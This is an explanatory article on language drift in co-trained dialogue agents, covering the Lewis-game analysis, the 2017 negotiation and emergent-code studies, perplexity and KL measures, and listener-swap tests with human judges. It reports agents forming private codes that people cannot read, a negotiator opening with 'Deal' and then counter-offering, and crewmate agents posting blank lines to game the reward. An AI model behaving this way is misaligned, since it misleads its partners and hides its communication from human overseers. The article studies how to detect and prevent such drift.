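# Testing co-trained dialogue agents with human partners and held-out simulators

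## What does it mean for an agent's language to become partner-specific?

A dialogue agent is a program that converses in ordinary language to complete a task, such as dividing goods with someone or describing a picture so that a partner can pick it out. Developers usually build one in two stages. They first train a model on human-written text (pretraining), which teaches it vocabulary, grammar and roughly how people use words. They then have it hold many conversations and score each one on whether the task succeeded. Reinforcement learning uses these scores, or rewards, to make choices that led to high scores more likely and choices that led to low scores less likely.

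The second stage needs a conversation partner. A training run takes thousands of conversations, more than most projects could hold with people, so developers replace the human with a second model, called a user simulator. They can keep the simulator fixed and train only the agent, or they can train both together on a shared or linked reward, which is called co-training. Self-play is co-training in which both sides are copies of one model.

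An agent's language is partner-specific to the extent that its success depends on private conventions, which are uses of words that a trained pair shares and outsiders don't. Unlike a fixed simulator, a co-trained partner can change how it interprets English, so if the agent starts to use a word oddly, the partner can learn the odd use and the pair's reward still goes up. A pair that relies on a private convention can therefore score very well together while a person reading the same messages can't understand them.

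### Why the reward does not fix meaning

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis described a simple game that isolates the problem. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses a version with two observations, two messages and two actions. A speaker sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue". A listener, who cannot see the shape, reads the message and presses the red or the blue button. Both earn a point if the listener presses red for the triangle or blue for the square. The reward depends only on the shape and the button, not on the message.

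Two codes therefore earn a perfect score when the speaker and listener both follow the same one. In the ordinary code, the speaker sends "push red" for the triangle and the listener presses red. In the swapped code, the speaker sends "push blue" for the triangle and the listener still presses red. But a speaker who uses the swapped code will fail every time with a listener who interprets the messages as ordinary English.

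Which code does training reach? Jacob and colleagues reduce each agent to a single number. Let *p* be the probability that the speaker sends the ordinary message for the shape it sees, and *q* the probability that the listener presses the button the message names. The pair succeeds with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*),

where the second term covers the rounds in which both depart from English and the two departures cancel. Training pushes each number in the direction that raises this quantity. The slope is *q* − ½ for the speaker and *p* − ½ for the listener, up to a constant factor that changes only the speed of learning. Each agent, in other words, moves towards whichever code its partner currently favours, and moves faster the more strongly the partner favours it.

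Jacob and colleagues use these slopes to prove that the initial value of *p* + *q* determines the outcome. If it is below 1, both numbers end at zero, which is the swapped code. This happens because the sum's distance from 1 grows exponentially during training, while the difference between the two agents shrinks.

If a listener starts at 0.7, so it mostly reads the messages as English, and a speaker starts at 0.2, the sum is 0.9. The speaker's slope is 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 and the listener's is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The speaker begins to move towards English, but the listener moves away from it faster. By the time the listener has fallen to 0.5, the speaker has risen only to about 0.28, and from there both fall to zero. The table shows the values from the equations through to the end.

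| Point in training | Speaker (*p*) | Listener (*q*) | Success within the pair | Speaker's success with an English-reading listener | Listener's success with an English-using speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Listener reaches one half | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Success within the pair rises throughout training, so a developer who watched only that column would think the run had gone well. But the listener, which understood English fairly well at the start, now gets every English instruction backwards. If the speaker had started at 0.4, the sum would have been 1.1 and the same listener would have ended up with the ordinary code.

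The result is exact for this game, but there are limits to how far it generalizes. Jacob and colleagues point out that one-number agents are built on the assumption that different messages call for different actions. Good pretraining should also put both agents above one half, which makes the sum exceed 1 and rules out the swap, so the result does not predict that two well-pretrained models will exchange "red" and "blue". The danger is more plausible at the edges of a vocabulary, where one agent starts out weak, and in large vocabularies that offer many equally rewarded ways to do the same thing.

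Adding a second task can keep the agents in the ordinary code when the reward alone does not. In the same paper, Jacob and colleagues add a speaker whose task pairs the shapes with the opposite buttons, and have one listener serve both speakers. If the two speakers start alike, their early effects on the listener cancel out, so they adapt to the listener before it changes. The listener then ends in the ordinary code whenever it starts above one half, whatever the speakers' shared starting point.

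Richer games leave even more room for partner-specific language. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, survey experiments in which neural networks start with meaningless symbols and share a reward. They conclude that agents develop a code sufficient for the task, and that hoping for anything more is "wishful thinking". In one game, a sender must tell a receiver which of two photographs is the target. The photographs show about 500 kinds of object, but the agents could succeed without naming any of them, using as few as two symbols to compare the brightness of patches in the two images. When other researchers replaced the photographs with random visual noise, agents that had trained on the photographs communicated about the noise nearly as well, so their symbols probably did not stand for kinds of object such as "dog" or "car".

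### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Language drift happens when an agent starts from English and moves away from it. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) describe three kinds of drift in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. Their agents also play a picture game, but the speaker starts as a captioning model trained on human descriptions of cartoon scenes, then adapts to a listener that is learning at the same time.

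Structural drift is a loss of grammar or fluency compared with ordinary language. One speaker, tuned on the reward with nothing to keep it close to its earlier training, described a scene as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Anyone can spot this without seeing the picture.

Semantic drift is the use of words in ways that conflict with their ordinary meaning. Another speaker produced "the tent is in the tree" when the tent was on the ground. The sentence is fine English, so a reader has to look at the scene to find out that "tree" has come to mean the ground.

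Pragmatic drift is harder to see because the message is fluent and literally true, but the trained partner reads more into it than a person would, or understands something different. In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a human listener could only guess which was the target. The co-trained listener picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence for something narrower, perhaps that the hat was yellow, or even that the target image had a lower pixel intensity. They do not establish which, and a single example cannot show how common such agreements are. It does show that an agent can send fluent, accurate English that doesn't tell a human listener which picture to pick.

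Researchers agree more on the kinds of language drift than on what to call them. *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of the field, traces an earlier split between syntactic and semantic drift to Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), and treats pragmatic drift as a later addition. One example it reproduces from that work shows why the split is useful. An agent trained on the reward alone captioned a photograph of an old man in a black jacket with a string that ended in "table table table". Adding a constraint that favoured likely English fixed most of the grammar, and the caption then mentioned the jacket but not its colour. It included the colour only when the researchers also tied the message to the image.

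"Semantic drift" has a wide and a narrow sense. Jacob and colleagues use it for any use of messages that is inconsistent with their natural-language meanings. In their formal analysis, drift has occurred when the listener's probability for the ordinary reading ends below one half. Lazaridou and colleagues use it more narrowly, for a message whose literal content does not fit the thing it describes. "Mike has a hat" is not drift in the narrow sense, because its literal content fits. It could well count as drift in the wide sense, since the pair uses the sentence to mean more than it means in English. A claim that a training method reduces semantic drift may therefore include or exclude such cases, depending on which definition it uses.

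### What researchers noticed in 2017

Two papers from June 2017 brought the problem into view from opposite ends. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 negotiations in which pairs of people divided a small pile of books, hats and balls, each person with private values for the items. They trained a model to imitate the human side and then improved it by reinforcement learning against another copy of the imitator. They kept that copy fixed, because they had found that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". The observation takes up one sentence in the paper, without examples or measurements. It is a report of something that went wrong on the way to another result, and it cannot tell us what kind of drift occurred or how much. Even with the partner fixed, the team added a round of imitation training after every four reinforcement updates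 to hold the agent to human language. (They call their method self-play, although only one side learns. In the stricter sense of the word it is training against a fixed simulator.)

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) trained two agents to communicate using symbols that had no meaning at the start. One agent saw an object with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, which allowed 64 combinations. The other had two rounds of questions to find out two of these attributes, and both earned the same reward for a correct answer. With 64 symbols available to each agent, they reached near-perfect reward in training, but the answering agent mostly ignored the questions. Instead, it used a codebook in which a pair of symbols identified the whole object. For example, 14 followed by 31 meant a red filled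 triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. On objects held out of training, success fell to 25.6% because the codebook had no entries for them.

Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabulary to 3 question symbols and 12 answer symbols, which did not help much because the same answer could mean different things in different rounds. Single symbols acquired steady meanings only when the researchers cut the answers to 4 symbols and erased the answering agent's memory between rounds. The symbol 1 then always meant blue in reply to a question about colour. This code is much easier to decipher than the codebook, but it is still private, because nothing in the game ties 1 to blue for anyone outside the pair.

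These agents did not start with English, so their codes are not a case of drift. The study found that shared reward does not by itself move agents towards human language. In the negotiation study, starting from human language was not enough, in at least one case, to keep a jointly trained pair using it.

### Pacts between people

People quickly form private conventions too. In 1996, the psychologists Brennan and Clark gave the name "conceptual pact" to an agreement between two speakers about what to call a thing. *When conceptual pacts are broken* (Metzing and Brennan, 2003) describes these pacts as temporary, flexible agreements to view an object in a particular way. After a few mentions, two people may settle on "the shiny cylinder" for something they could as easily have called "the silver pipe". Lazaridou and colleagues use the same term for whatever their agents had agreed about Mike's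 hat.

*From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the experiments behind the idea of partner-specific language. In the usual design, one person repeatedly describes the same set of odd figures to another. A speaker might first call a figure "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand". After three to six repetitions, this can shrink to "martini", which people who missed the earlier rounds often cannot follow. When Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) replaced the listener with a newcomer after six rounds, speakers went back to long descriptions and then worked out new short ones with the new partner. Comprehension failures stayed rare throughout, at about 2.3%.

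The fault in a co-trained agent is that it doesn't return to common usage when its partner changes, not that it uses short, opaque labels. A human speaker who has been saying "martini" for ten minutes goes back to the longer description with a stranger, while an agent that has learned to say "Mike has a hat" says it to every partner.

Hawkins and colleagues propose a statistical model of how people adapt their language to each partner, with learning at two levels. A speaker has stable expectations about what words mean in the community and adjusts them separately for each new partner. Adjustments that prove useful with many partners slowly change the shared expectations. An experiment in which communities of eight drew pictures for one another is consistent with this model. Participants went back to fuller drawings with their first few new partners and gradually did so less with later ones,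 but there were only four communities, so the evidence is limited. Hawkins and colleagues note that many computational models of convention lack the two levels and instead update one representation of language, which they use with every partner. This describes a typical co-trained agent fairly well. Training adjusts its single set of weights to suit one partner, and it has had no chance to learn that partners differ because it has never met a second one.

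### Conventions and fitted strategies

An agent can fail with a new partner for reasons other than language. The negotiating agents of Lewis and colleagues tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. The simulated partner usually gave in. People understood the demand but often walked away, even though no deal meant no points. The most heavily optimised agent reached agreement in 94.4% of its dialogues with the simulator and 57.2% of those with people. An agent trained only by imitation also dropped, from 87.9% to 76.5%, so reward does not explain the whole fall, but Lewis and colleagues attribute the extra failures largely to the aggressive tactics.

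The stubborn negotiator's behavior is a fitted strategy, a way of acting that works because of how one particular partner behaves. A private convention would need a different fix. Its word meanings are partly arbitrary, since other words would have served the pair equally well, and a glossary would let an outsider join in. A glossary wouldn't help the stubborn negotiator, whose words already have their usual meanings. It needs a partner who gives in more easily or a different way of negotiating.

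The distinction also affects how to read studies with a fixed simulator. A fixed partner cannot adapt to the agent, so a private convention in the full sense requires co-training. The distinction is less clear when the agent takes advantage of how the fixed partner misreads people. Lewis and colleagues found that their agent often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated human partners. They attribute this to the human dialogues, where such openings come near the end and further bargaining rarely follows, so using them in simulated conversations makes the offer more likely to be accepted. "Deal" has lost its ordinary meaning, as in semantic drift, but only the agent has changed its usage, while the fixed partner is responding to a pattern already in its training data.

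## What can perplexity and other text-only measures show?

The easiest way to look for drift is to save the agent's messages during training and compare them with ordinary English. This requires no new partner or volunteers, so a developer can repeat it every few thousand steps. Such text-only measures catch broken grammar well but are much worse at detecting changes in meaning, because a transcript doesn't show how the agent's partner understood the messages.

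### Perplexity and the choice of reference model

Perplexity is computed with a reference language model, a fixed model of ordinary text that gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability in light of the tokens before it. For a message of *T* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(token *t* | earlier tokens) ).

Many papers leave off the exponential and report the average inside the brackets, called the negative log-likelihood (NLL). Suppose the reference model gives the four tokens of a message the probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. Their product is 0.01, and its negative natural logarithm is 4.61. Dividing by four gives an NLL of 1.15 per token, and exp(1.15) gives a perplexity of about 3.16. The message would have the same perplexity if every token had been one of 3.16 equally likely options.

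The formula for perplexity has no term for the partner. A listener may take "Mike has a hat" literally or as a code for a yellow hat, and the perplexity is the same either way. It changes only if the speaker chooses different words.

An unconditional reference model scores the words alone, while a conditional one also receives the image, the goal or the state of the dialogue. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on protecting language models from harmful fine-tuning, uses a conditional definition that scores a response given the query. The difference matters for a sentence like "the tent is in the tree". An unconditional model is unlikely to penalize it much, but a good captioning model that receives a picture of a tent on the ground should give "tree" a low probability. "Mike has a hat" would probably score well under both models, because it is true of the picture.

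A chat assistant is probably a bad choice of unconditional model, although it is the obvious one today. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to act as assistants. The instruction-tuned models assigned very low perplexity to their own text and much higher perplexity to human dialogue. The pretrained models scored the two about equally. If the reference model were an assistant, an agent could therefore improve its score by sounding more like a chatbot and less like a person.

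### Divergence from the pretrained agent

A developer can also use the agent's pretrained version as the reference. For every token the trained agent produces, the developer takes the logarithm of its probability under the trained agent divided by its probability under the pretrained one. The average over many messages estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. In the four-token example, if the trained agent now gives every token a probability of 0.8, it has become much more likely to produce the same message, and the log ratio for the whole message is log(0.41/0.01), or about 3.7.

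Perplexity can give a different picture depending on which model scores which text. Suppose people describe a certain picture as "a child on a rock" 70% of the time and "a boy on a stone" 30% of the time, and the reference model has learned these proportions. After training, an agent uses the first sentence 99% of the time and the second 1%. If we treat each sentence as a single token, the agent's messages have a perplexity of 1.44 under the reference model, while human descriptions have a perplexity of 1.84, so the agent's messages look more human than the human ones. If we instead score the human descriptions with the agent's probabilities, perplexity is 4.0, because the agent has almost stopped using a sentence that people use often.

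*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tracked language models during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. As training went on, the models' responses had lower and lower perplexity under the original model, while the original model's solutions, right or wrong, became less likely under the trained models. These models had no conversation partner, but the results show that reinforcement learning doesn't always raise perplexity. It can also narrow an agent's language to the most predictable part of what it could already say.

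### What the translation games measured

The most detailed text-only measurements of co-trained agents come from 2019 and 2020. The agents were small recurrent networks, much weaker than current language models, so their scores are out of date, but they are still useful for comparing the measures.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game in which one agent translates a picture's French caption into English and a second translates that English into German. Both had learned to translate from transcripts of talks and kept learning during the game, where reward depended only on the German. Each picture also had an English caption written by a person, which showed roughly what the first agent should have written. The researchers compared the agent's English with that caption using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many of a text's short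 word sequences, or n-grams, also occur in a human reference.

Training on the task alone raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51 and cut the English score from 27.18 to 12.38. Most of the drift in English seems to have been unnecessary. In a control run, Lee and colleagues froze the first agent and trained only the second, and the German score still reached 22.37, about three quarters of the gain, with the English unchanged.

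They then added the log-likelihood of the English message, under a separate language model, to the first agent's reward. With a language model trained on Wikipedia text, the English score recovered to 21.63. Adding a reward for messages that matched the picture raised it to 23.65. In the researchers' plots, however, agents with only the language-model reward had slightly lower NLL than agents with both rewards, although their messages had moved further from the human captions. A developer who chose between the two methods by perplexity would therefore have picked the one with more drift.

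Word counts help explain why. For each part of speech, Lee and colleagues measured what share of the words in the human reference the agent also produced. The language-model reward raised this share from 57% to 72% for determiners such as "the", but lowered it from 32% to 21% for adjectives. The agent was becoming more grammatical but less descriptive. It also overused quotation marks, which are common in language models' training text but rare in captions.

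Vocabulary size is harder to interpret because drift can raise or lower it. On the captions, the pretrained agent used 2,867 different tokens. Training on the task alone raised that to 3,197, and adding the language-model reward reduced it to 2,438. The number of different tokens per sentence was more informative, falling from 12.0 to 9.2 under task training alone because the agent repeated itself.

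One agent trained on the task alone started to write "punk" for "child". In the 35 development examples whose reference contained "child", it used "punk" 15 times, though no training text linked the two words. Counting substitutions against human references reveals this. Perplexity would not single it out, because "a punk" is ordinary English and the rest of these messages was garbled.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used the same game to test a training method. A copy of the agent, the teacher, first practises the task with its partner. The original, the student, then briefly imitates the teacher's messages, and the cycle starts again from the student. The brief imitation is meant to pass on regular patterns and lose the odd ones. The researchers measured NLL with a language model trained on captions. They also tested whether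 an image-retrieval model could use each message to find the right picture among 20. Because this second test uses images as well as text, it is a useful check on NLL.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | NLL of messages (lower is more expected) | Right picture found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task alone | 27.11 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Task alone, message length capped | 26.94 | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
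| Task plus continued training on human translations | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

If these NLL values are averages per token, they correspond to a perplexity of about 12 for the pretrained agent, 206 for training on the task alone and 9 for seeded iterated learning. NLL clearly identifies the worst run, where the agent padded its messages with full stops and invented words such as "acacgame". It is a poor way to compare the better runs. Seeded iterated learning has the best NLL, well below the pretrained agent's, yet its messages were no better than the pretrained agent's for identifying the picture. The agent that kept training on human translations has a slightly worse NLL than the pretrained one but the highest retrieval score. Capping message length raised retrieval from 9.7% to 18.9% but barely changed NLL.

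Averages also hide failures on rare words. For a picture of a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the agent with the best NLL wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". The pretrained agent wrote "a man named after a rock man", which is fluent but no more useful. The agents had not yet trained together when that error appeared, so drift didn't cause it, and only a comparison with the pretrained agent would show this.

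In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) measured both the NLL of the agent's messages under a fixed model and the likelihood of human translations under the trained agent. Seeded iterated learning did well on the first measure, but on the second it did much worse than continued training on human text. The agent's messages looked like good English, but the agent had become a worse model of what people write. Combining the two methods gave better NLL and improved the second score, though not to the level of continued training on human text alone.

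The follow-up also shows why one measurement is not enough. The method that reused human text looked stable for about 150,000 training steps, and then its English score collapsed. A developer who stopped checking before that point would have missed the collapse.

### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Published perplexity curves for modern language models trained together are hard to find. In the closest recent case, *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Sarkar, Xia and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters to play a version of *Among Us*, a game in which crewmates must discuss what they have seen and vote out a hidden imposter. A penalty on divergence from the original model was meant to keep the discussion in English. When the researchers set it too low, all their reinforcement-trained models were producing random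 tokens within a few iterations and stopped improving at the game. The paper does not report perplexities for this failure, but a perplexity check would surely have caught it.

A second failure would have been much harder to catch with perplexity. When all the crewmates trained at once, they sometimes learned to output blank lines on their turns, so that only the imposter spoke, and everyone voted the speaker out. This private convention gave nearly perfect win rates in the first round of training, but it would fail with any crewmate who didn't know it. Perplexity has almost nothing to score in a blank line. The researchers prevented the failure by keeping one crewmate frozen during training.

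*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) did track perplexity over time, in pairs of language models that adapt within a conversation. Their weights never change, so this is not co-training, but it shows how perplexity changes when a pair invents a code. One agent sees the symptoms of a fictional alien patient and the other knows the treatments. Every character they send uses up part of a time budget. With a generous budget and no chance to confer between rounds, the pairs stayed in English, and their messages averaged a perplexity of about 320 under GPT-2, an English language model from 2019. With a tight budget and a chance to confer, the average was about 1,700. By then, a pair could shorten a long instruction about sounding a gentle tone for 12 seconds to "@L12gA".

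Another approach tests whether other models can understand the text, instead of using the reference model's probabilities. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before answering a school maths problem. They define drift as the model's KL divergence from human language, but computing it would require the full distribution of human language, so they measured legibility instead. They cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, hid the question, and had three other language models guess the answer the original model would give. For two of the three models they trained, reasoning learned by reinforcement was less legible than reasoning learned by imitating worked solutions. The third, which already solved many of the problems and mostly had to learn when to stop, showed virtually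 no difference. For the first two, copies trained from different random seeds also had more trouble reading one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after imitation.

Testing whether a reader can use the text addresses the real concern more directly than measuring the text's probability. But the result depends on where in the reasoning the answer becomes visible. A model that does its arithmetic late would appear less legible even if the meanings of its words had not changed. The finding also comes from single models writing for themselves, so we cannot infer from it how far a pair of dialogue agents would drift.

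### How the scores go wrong

Repetition can make perplexity look better. Suppose the agent sends the four-token message from earlier, which has a perplexity of 3.16, four times in a row. A capable reference model will soon predict the repetition. If it gives each of the 12 repeated tokens a probability of 0.9, perplexity for the whole message drops to 1.44. The total log-probability gets worse, falling from −4.61 to −5.87, because every extra token adds a negative term. The total therefore favours short messages, while perplexity, which is based on the average, can favour long, repetitive ones. It helps to report message length and repeated n-grams alongside either measure. In the translation games, Lee and colleagues had to cap messages at the length of the French sentence because the agent kept sending the same token.

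Specialist language, by contrast, raises perplexity. The alien-patient pairs scored 320 while still writing English, probably in part because clipped instructions about an imaginary creature are unlike anything in GPT-2's training text. An engineer's correct shorthand could score worse than a fluent but meaningless sentence. Absolute values are therefore not very informative, and neither are comparisons between reference models that split words into tokens differently.

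A more serious problem arises when the same language model is used for both the training penalty and the test. An agent rewarded for text to which that model assigns a high probability will learn to produce it, including text whose probability the model overestimates. In the 2019 translation study, the model used to compute the NLL curves was also one of the models used in the reward. Lu and colleagues likewise used a language model trained on the same caption collection for their NLL test and for two of the penalties they compared. A good score in these cases shows that the penalty worked as an optimisation target. Testing whether the agent still writes ordinary English requires a second language model that had no part in training, preferably one from another family and trained on other text.

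Asking a language model to rate fluency doesn't avoid this problem. Kang and colleagues cite work in which training a model against a judge's scores made it assign lower probability to real human responses. They add that a judge who reads one response at a time can't detect when an agent's responses are all alike, so an agent that always gives the most human-sounding reply will score higher than real people, whose replies vary. They instead compare whole collections of text. One such measure, MAUVE, turns each message into a vector, groups similar ones, and scores how closely the agent's messages and the human ones match in their coverage of the groups, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. Pretrained models scored 0.95 to 0.97 against human text in three collections of online conversation, and instruction-tuned models scored substantially lower. MAUVE would detect that an agent had narrowed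 to a few stock phrases, but not that one of those phrases had acquired a private meaning.

### What a rise in perplexity establishes

If the reference model, the tasks and the handling of length all stay fixed, a rise in perplexity means that the agent's messages have become less like the text the reference model learned from. A large rise, together with messages that look broken to a reader, is good evidence of structural drift. Attributing that drift to co-training also requires a control run that trains the same agent on the same tasks with a frozen partner. If perplexity rises equally in both runs, the task or the reward is a more likely cause than two agents adapting to each other.

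A rise in perplexity does not establish that outsiders will fail to understand the messages. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced one member of each pair with a newcomer who could read up to ten earlier rounds but not the discussions in which the pair had agreed on its code. One pair of GPT 5.4 agents used messages like "p1 L 20 g" and succeeded in 84.8% of rounds, which rose to 97.0% with a newcomer. A pair of Opus 4.7 agents used the more English-looking "tone all6 from Lf 20 gentle, let fade", and their success rate fell from 72.7% to 48.5% after the swap. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, and two others they give show the opposite pattern, with the English-like code working better after the swap. They conclude that resemblance to English was not a key factor in whether a newcomer could learn the code.

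## How can fluent messages change meaning, and which tests reveal it?

When two agents train together, the speaker can start to use an ordinary sentence in new situations, and the listener can start to respond to it in a new way. These changes may not be visible in the text. To detect them, researchers compare the listener's response to a message with an outsider's. They can also alter the message and check whether the listener's response changes as it should.

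### A picture game with three listeners

The picture game that Lazaridou and colleagues ran in 2020 is still the fullest comparison of this kind. It uses 10,000 cartoon scenes, each with about six human-written captions. In every round the speaker and the listener see the same two pictures, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker sends a message and the listener picks a picture, with a 50% chance of being right by guessing. Both receive +1 if the choice is right and −1 if it is wrong.

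The researchers first measured how well people do on difficult pairs, where the two pictures look alike. They showed human listeners a caption that a person had written for the target. Listeners found the target 81% of the time when the caption was picked at random, and 97% of the time when a human speaker looked at both pictures and chose the caption that best told them apart. Each figure comes from only 50 rounds, but the difference makes sense. A true, fluent sentence often fits both pictures, so a good speaker also has to choose what to mention.

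Each speaker was then scored with three types of listener. The joint listener had trained alongside the speaker, so its result is the matched score. The fixed listener had learned beforehand from human captions, which were chosen by a simple word-overlap rule to distinguish the target, and it never changed. Human listeners made 400 judgements per speaker. Each session mixed messages from several speakers so that people could not get used to one speaker's habits.

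The speakers differ in how far the reward could change their language:

- The emergent speaker starts with 100 meaningless symbols and learns only from the reward.
- The captioner learns only from human captions and never receives a reward.
- The fine-tuned speakers start as the captioner and then learn from the reward, with or without a KL penalty for moving away from the original.
- The multi-task speakers learn captioning and the game at the same time, with a low or a high weight on captioning.
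- The rerankers leave the captioner frozen. They draw 20 captions from it and learn only which one to send.

There are two types of reranker. The product-of-experts reranker learns to score how well a caption suits the task, and its regularised version multiplies this score by the captioner's probability for the caption. The noisy-channel reranker learns to predict which picture a listener would choose after reading each caption, and also uses the captioner's probability.

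The table shows success on the difficult pairs. The last column gives the log-probability of the messages under a language model that does not see the picture. Values closer to zero mean more predictable text.

| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | Human listener | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent code | 0.98 | – | 0.50 | – |
| Captioner, likeliest word at each step | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 | −8.63 |
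| Reward fine-tuning, no KL penalty | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −442.00 |
| Reward fine-tuning, KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 | −11.75 |
| Multi-task, low weight on captioning | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −18.08 |
| Multi-task, high weight on captioning | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −10.68 |
| Product of experts | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 | −10.18 |
| Product of experts, regularised | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.78 | −8.95 |
| Noisy channel | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 | −10.02 |

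The matched score poorly predicts how well people understand a speaker. Across the eight speakers that use English, it differs from the human score by about 13 percentage points on average, while the fixed listener's score differs by about 3. The emergent speaker has the best matched score, but people who read its messages do no better than chance.

The captioner serves as a control because its joint listener could adapt to it, but it never learned from that listener's rewards. Its matched and human scores are almost the same. Every speaker with a large gap between these scores learned from a joint listener. The noisy-channel reranker also learned from a joint listener but has no such gap, so joint training doesn't always produce one.

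A developer who checked only the matched score could easily miss the problem. Fine-tuning the captioner with the KL penalty raised its matched score from 0.77 to 0.79 but lowered its human score from 0.78 to 0.69. The penalty limited the loss, since the human score fell to 0.62 without it.

### Fluency puts the speakers in the wrong order

Log-probability easily identifies the worst speaker, which repeats "camping" and scores −442, but it can mislead when used to compare the better ones. The regularised product-of-experts reranker scores −8.95 and the noisy-channel reranker −10.02, so the product-of-experts messages are typically about three times as probable. Yet people found the target 78% of the time with those messages and 86% of the time with the noisy-channel reranker's. With 400 judgements per speaker, the 8-point difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due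 to chance.

A reference model that is given the target picture makes the same mistake, scoring the regularised reranker at −7.94 and the noisy-channel reranker at −8.59. The better-scoring messages are therefore no worse as descriptions of the target. Neither reference model accounts for the other picture, so a caption that would suit many scenes gets a high probability even though it is unlikely to distinguish two similar ones. In one example, the regularised reranker sent "mike and jenny are sitting on the ground" and the noisy-channel reranker sent "jenny is wearing a funny hat".

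Lazaridou and colleagues also checked whether each measure could predict which individual messages people would understand, across nine English-speaking models (the eight in the table and a second version of the captioner). The text-only log-probability predicted human success for three of the nine models, and the log-probability given the picture predicted it for none. The number of words a message shared with human captions of the target predicted success for six. None of the measures worked for the noisy-channel reranker, the speaker that people understood best.

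### Drift in sentences that people wrote

These results leave open whether pragmatic drift can occur on its own, because a low human score might come from small errors in grammar or accuracy that the automatic measures missed. To rule this out, the researchers ran a further experiment in which the speaker, a product-of-experts reranker, could only choose from up to five captions that people had written for the target picture. Every message was therefore fluent and, assuming the captioners were accurate, true.

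They then varied how much of the two agents could learn from the game. Each agent processes the pictures with an image network already trained to recognise objects. They first froze both image networks, then let the speaker's change, and finally let both change.

| What could learn in addition to the joint listener's reading of captions | Joint listener | Human listener | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
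| The speaker's choice of caption | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| The speaker's choice and its image network | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| The speaker's choice and both image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

The more the pair could adapt, the better it did together and the worse people did with the same kind of message. The joint score might have risen simply because the image network learned to notice more during the game. But that would give the speaker no reason to choose captions that are less useful to people, so the fall in people's score from 0.92 to 0.88 is more informative than the rise, though less certain. If these scores rest on 400 judgements each, like those in the main comparison, the fall is a little under two standard errors. The middle condition lies between the other two, which makes a real effect more plausible, but 4 points is not a precise estimate.

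A speaker can build a private code out of other people's sentences because its choice of sentence can carry information. Picking one of five captions can convey up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and a listener choosing between two pictures needs only one bit. Suppose the speaker comes to prefer captions about clothes when the target is the darker picture and captions about actions when it is the lighter one. Each caption is true, but the listener can learn to choose by brightness without relying on what the caption says. A person who has never played with this speaker would take the caption literally and, for example, look for a hat if it mentioned one.

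This experiment produced the sentence "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. To find out what the pair used the sentence to signal, researchers could alter the pictures and keep the sentence the same. If the joint listener changes its choice when Mike's yellow hat becomes blue, the sentence probably signals the hat's colour. If it changes its choice when the whole picture becomes brighter, the sentence probably signals brightness.

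For routine use, Lazaridou and colleagues propose the joint score minus the human score as a stand-in for pragmatic drift. This difference is useful, but a value of zero doesn't rule out drift. People sometimes understand a speaker better than its own listener does because they know more about the world. In the first row of the table, they scored 4 points higher. That advantage could cancel out the loss caused by a pair's private conventions.

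### A model as the outside listener

The fixed listener is cheaper than human judges, and its scores closely matched theirs in the main comparison, where no speaker had trained with it. When Lazaridou and colleagues then trained four of the speakers with it, the agreement got worse. The multi-task speaker with a low weight on captioning had scored 0.71 with both the fixed listener and people. After this training, it scored 0.80 with the listener and 0.68 with people. The product-of-experts reranker went from 0.81 with both to 0.93 with the listener and 0.86 with people.

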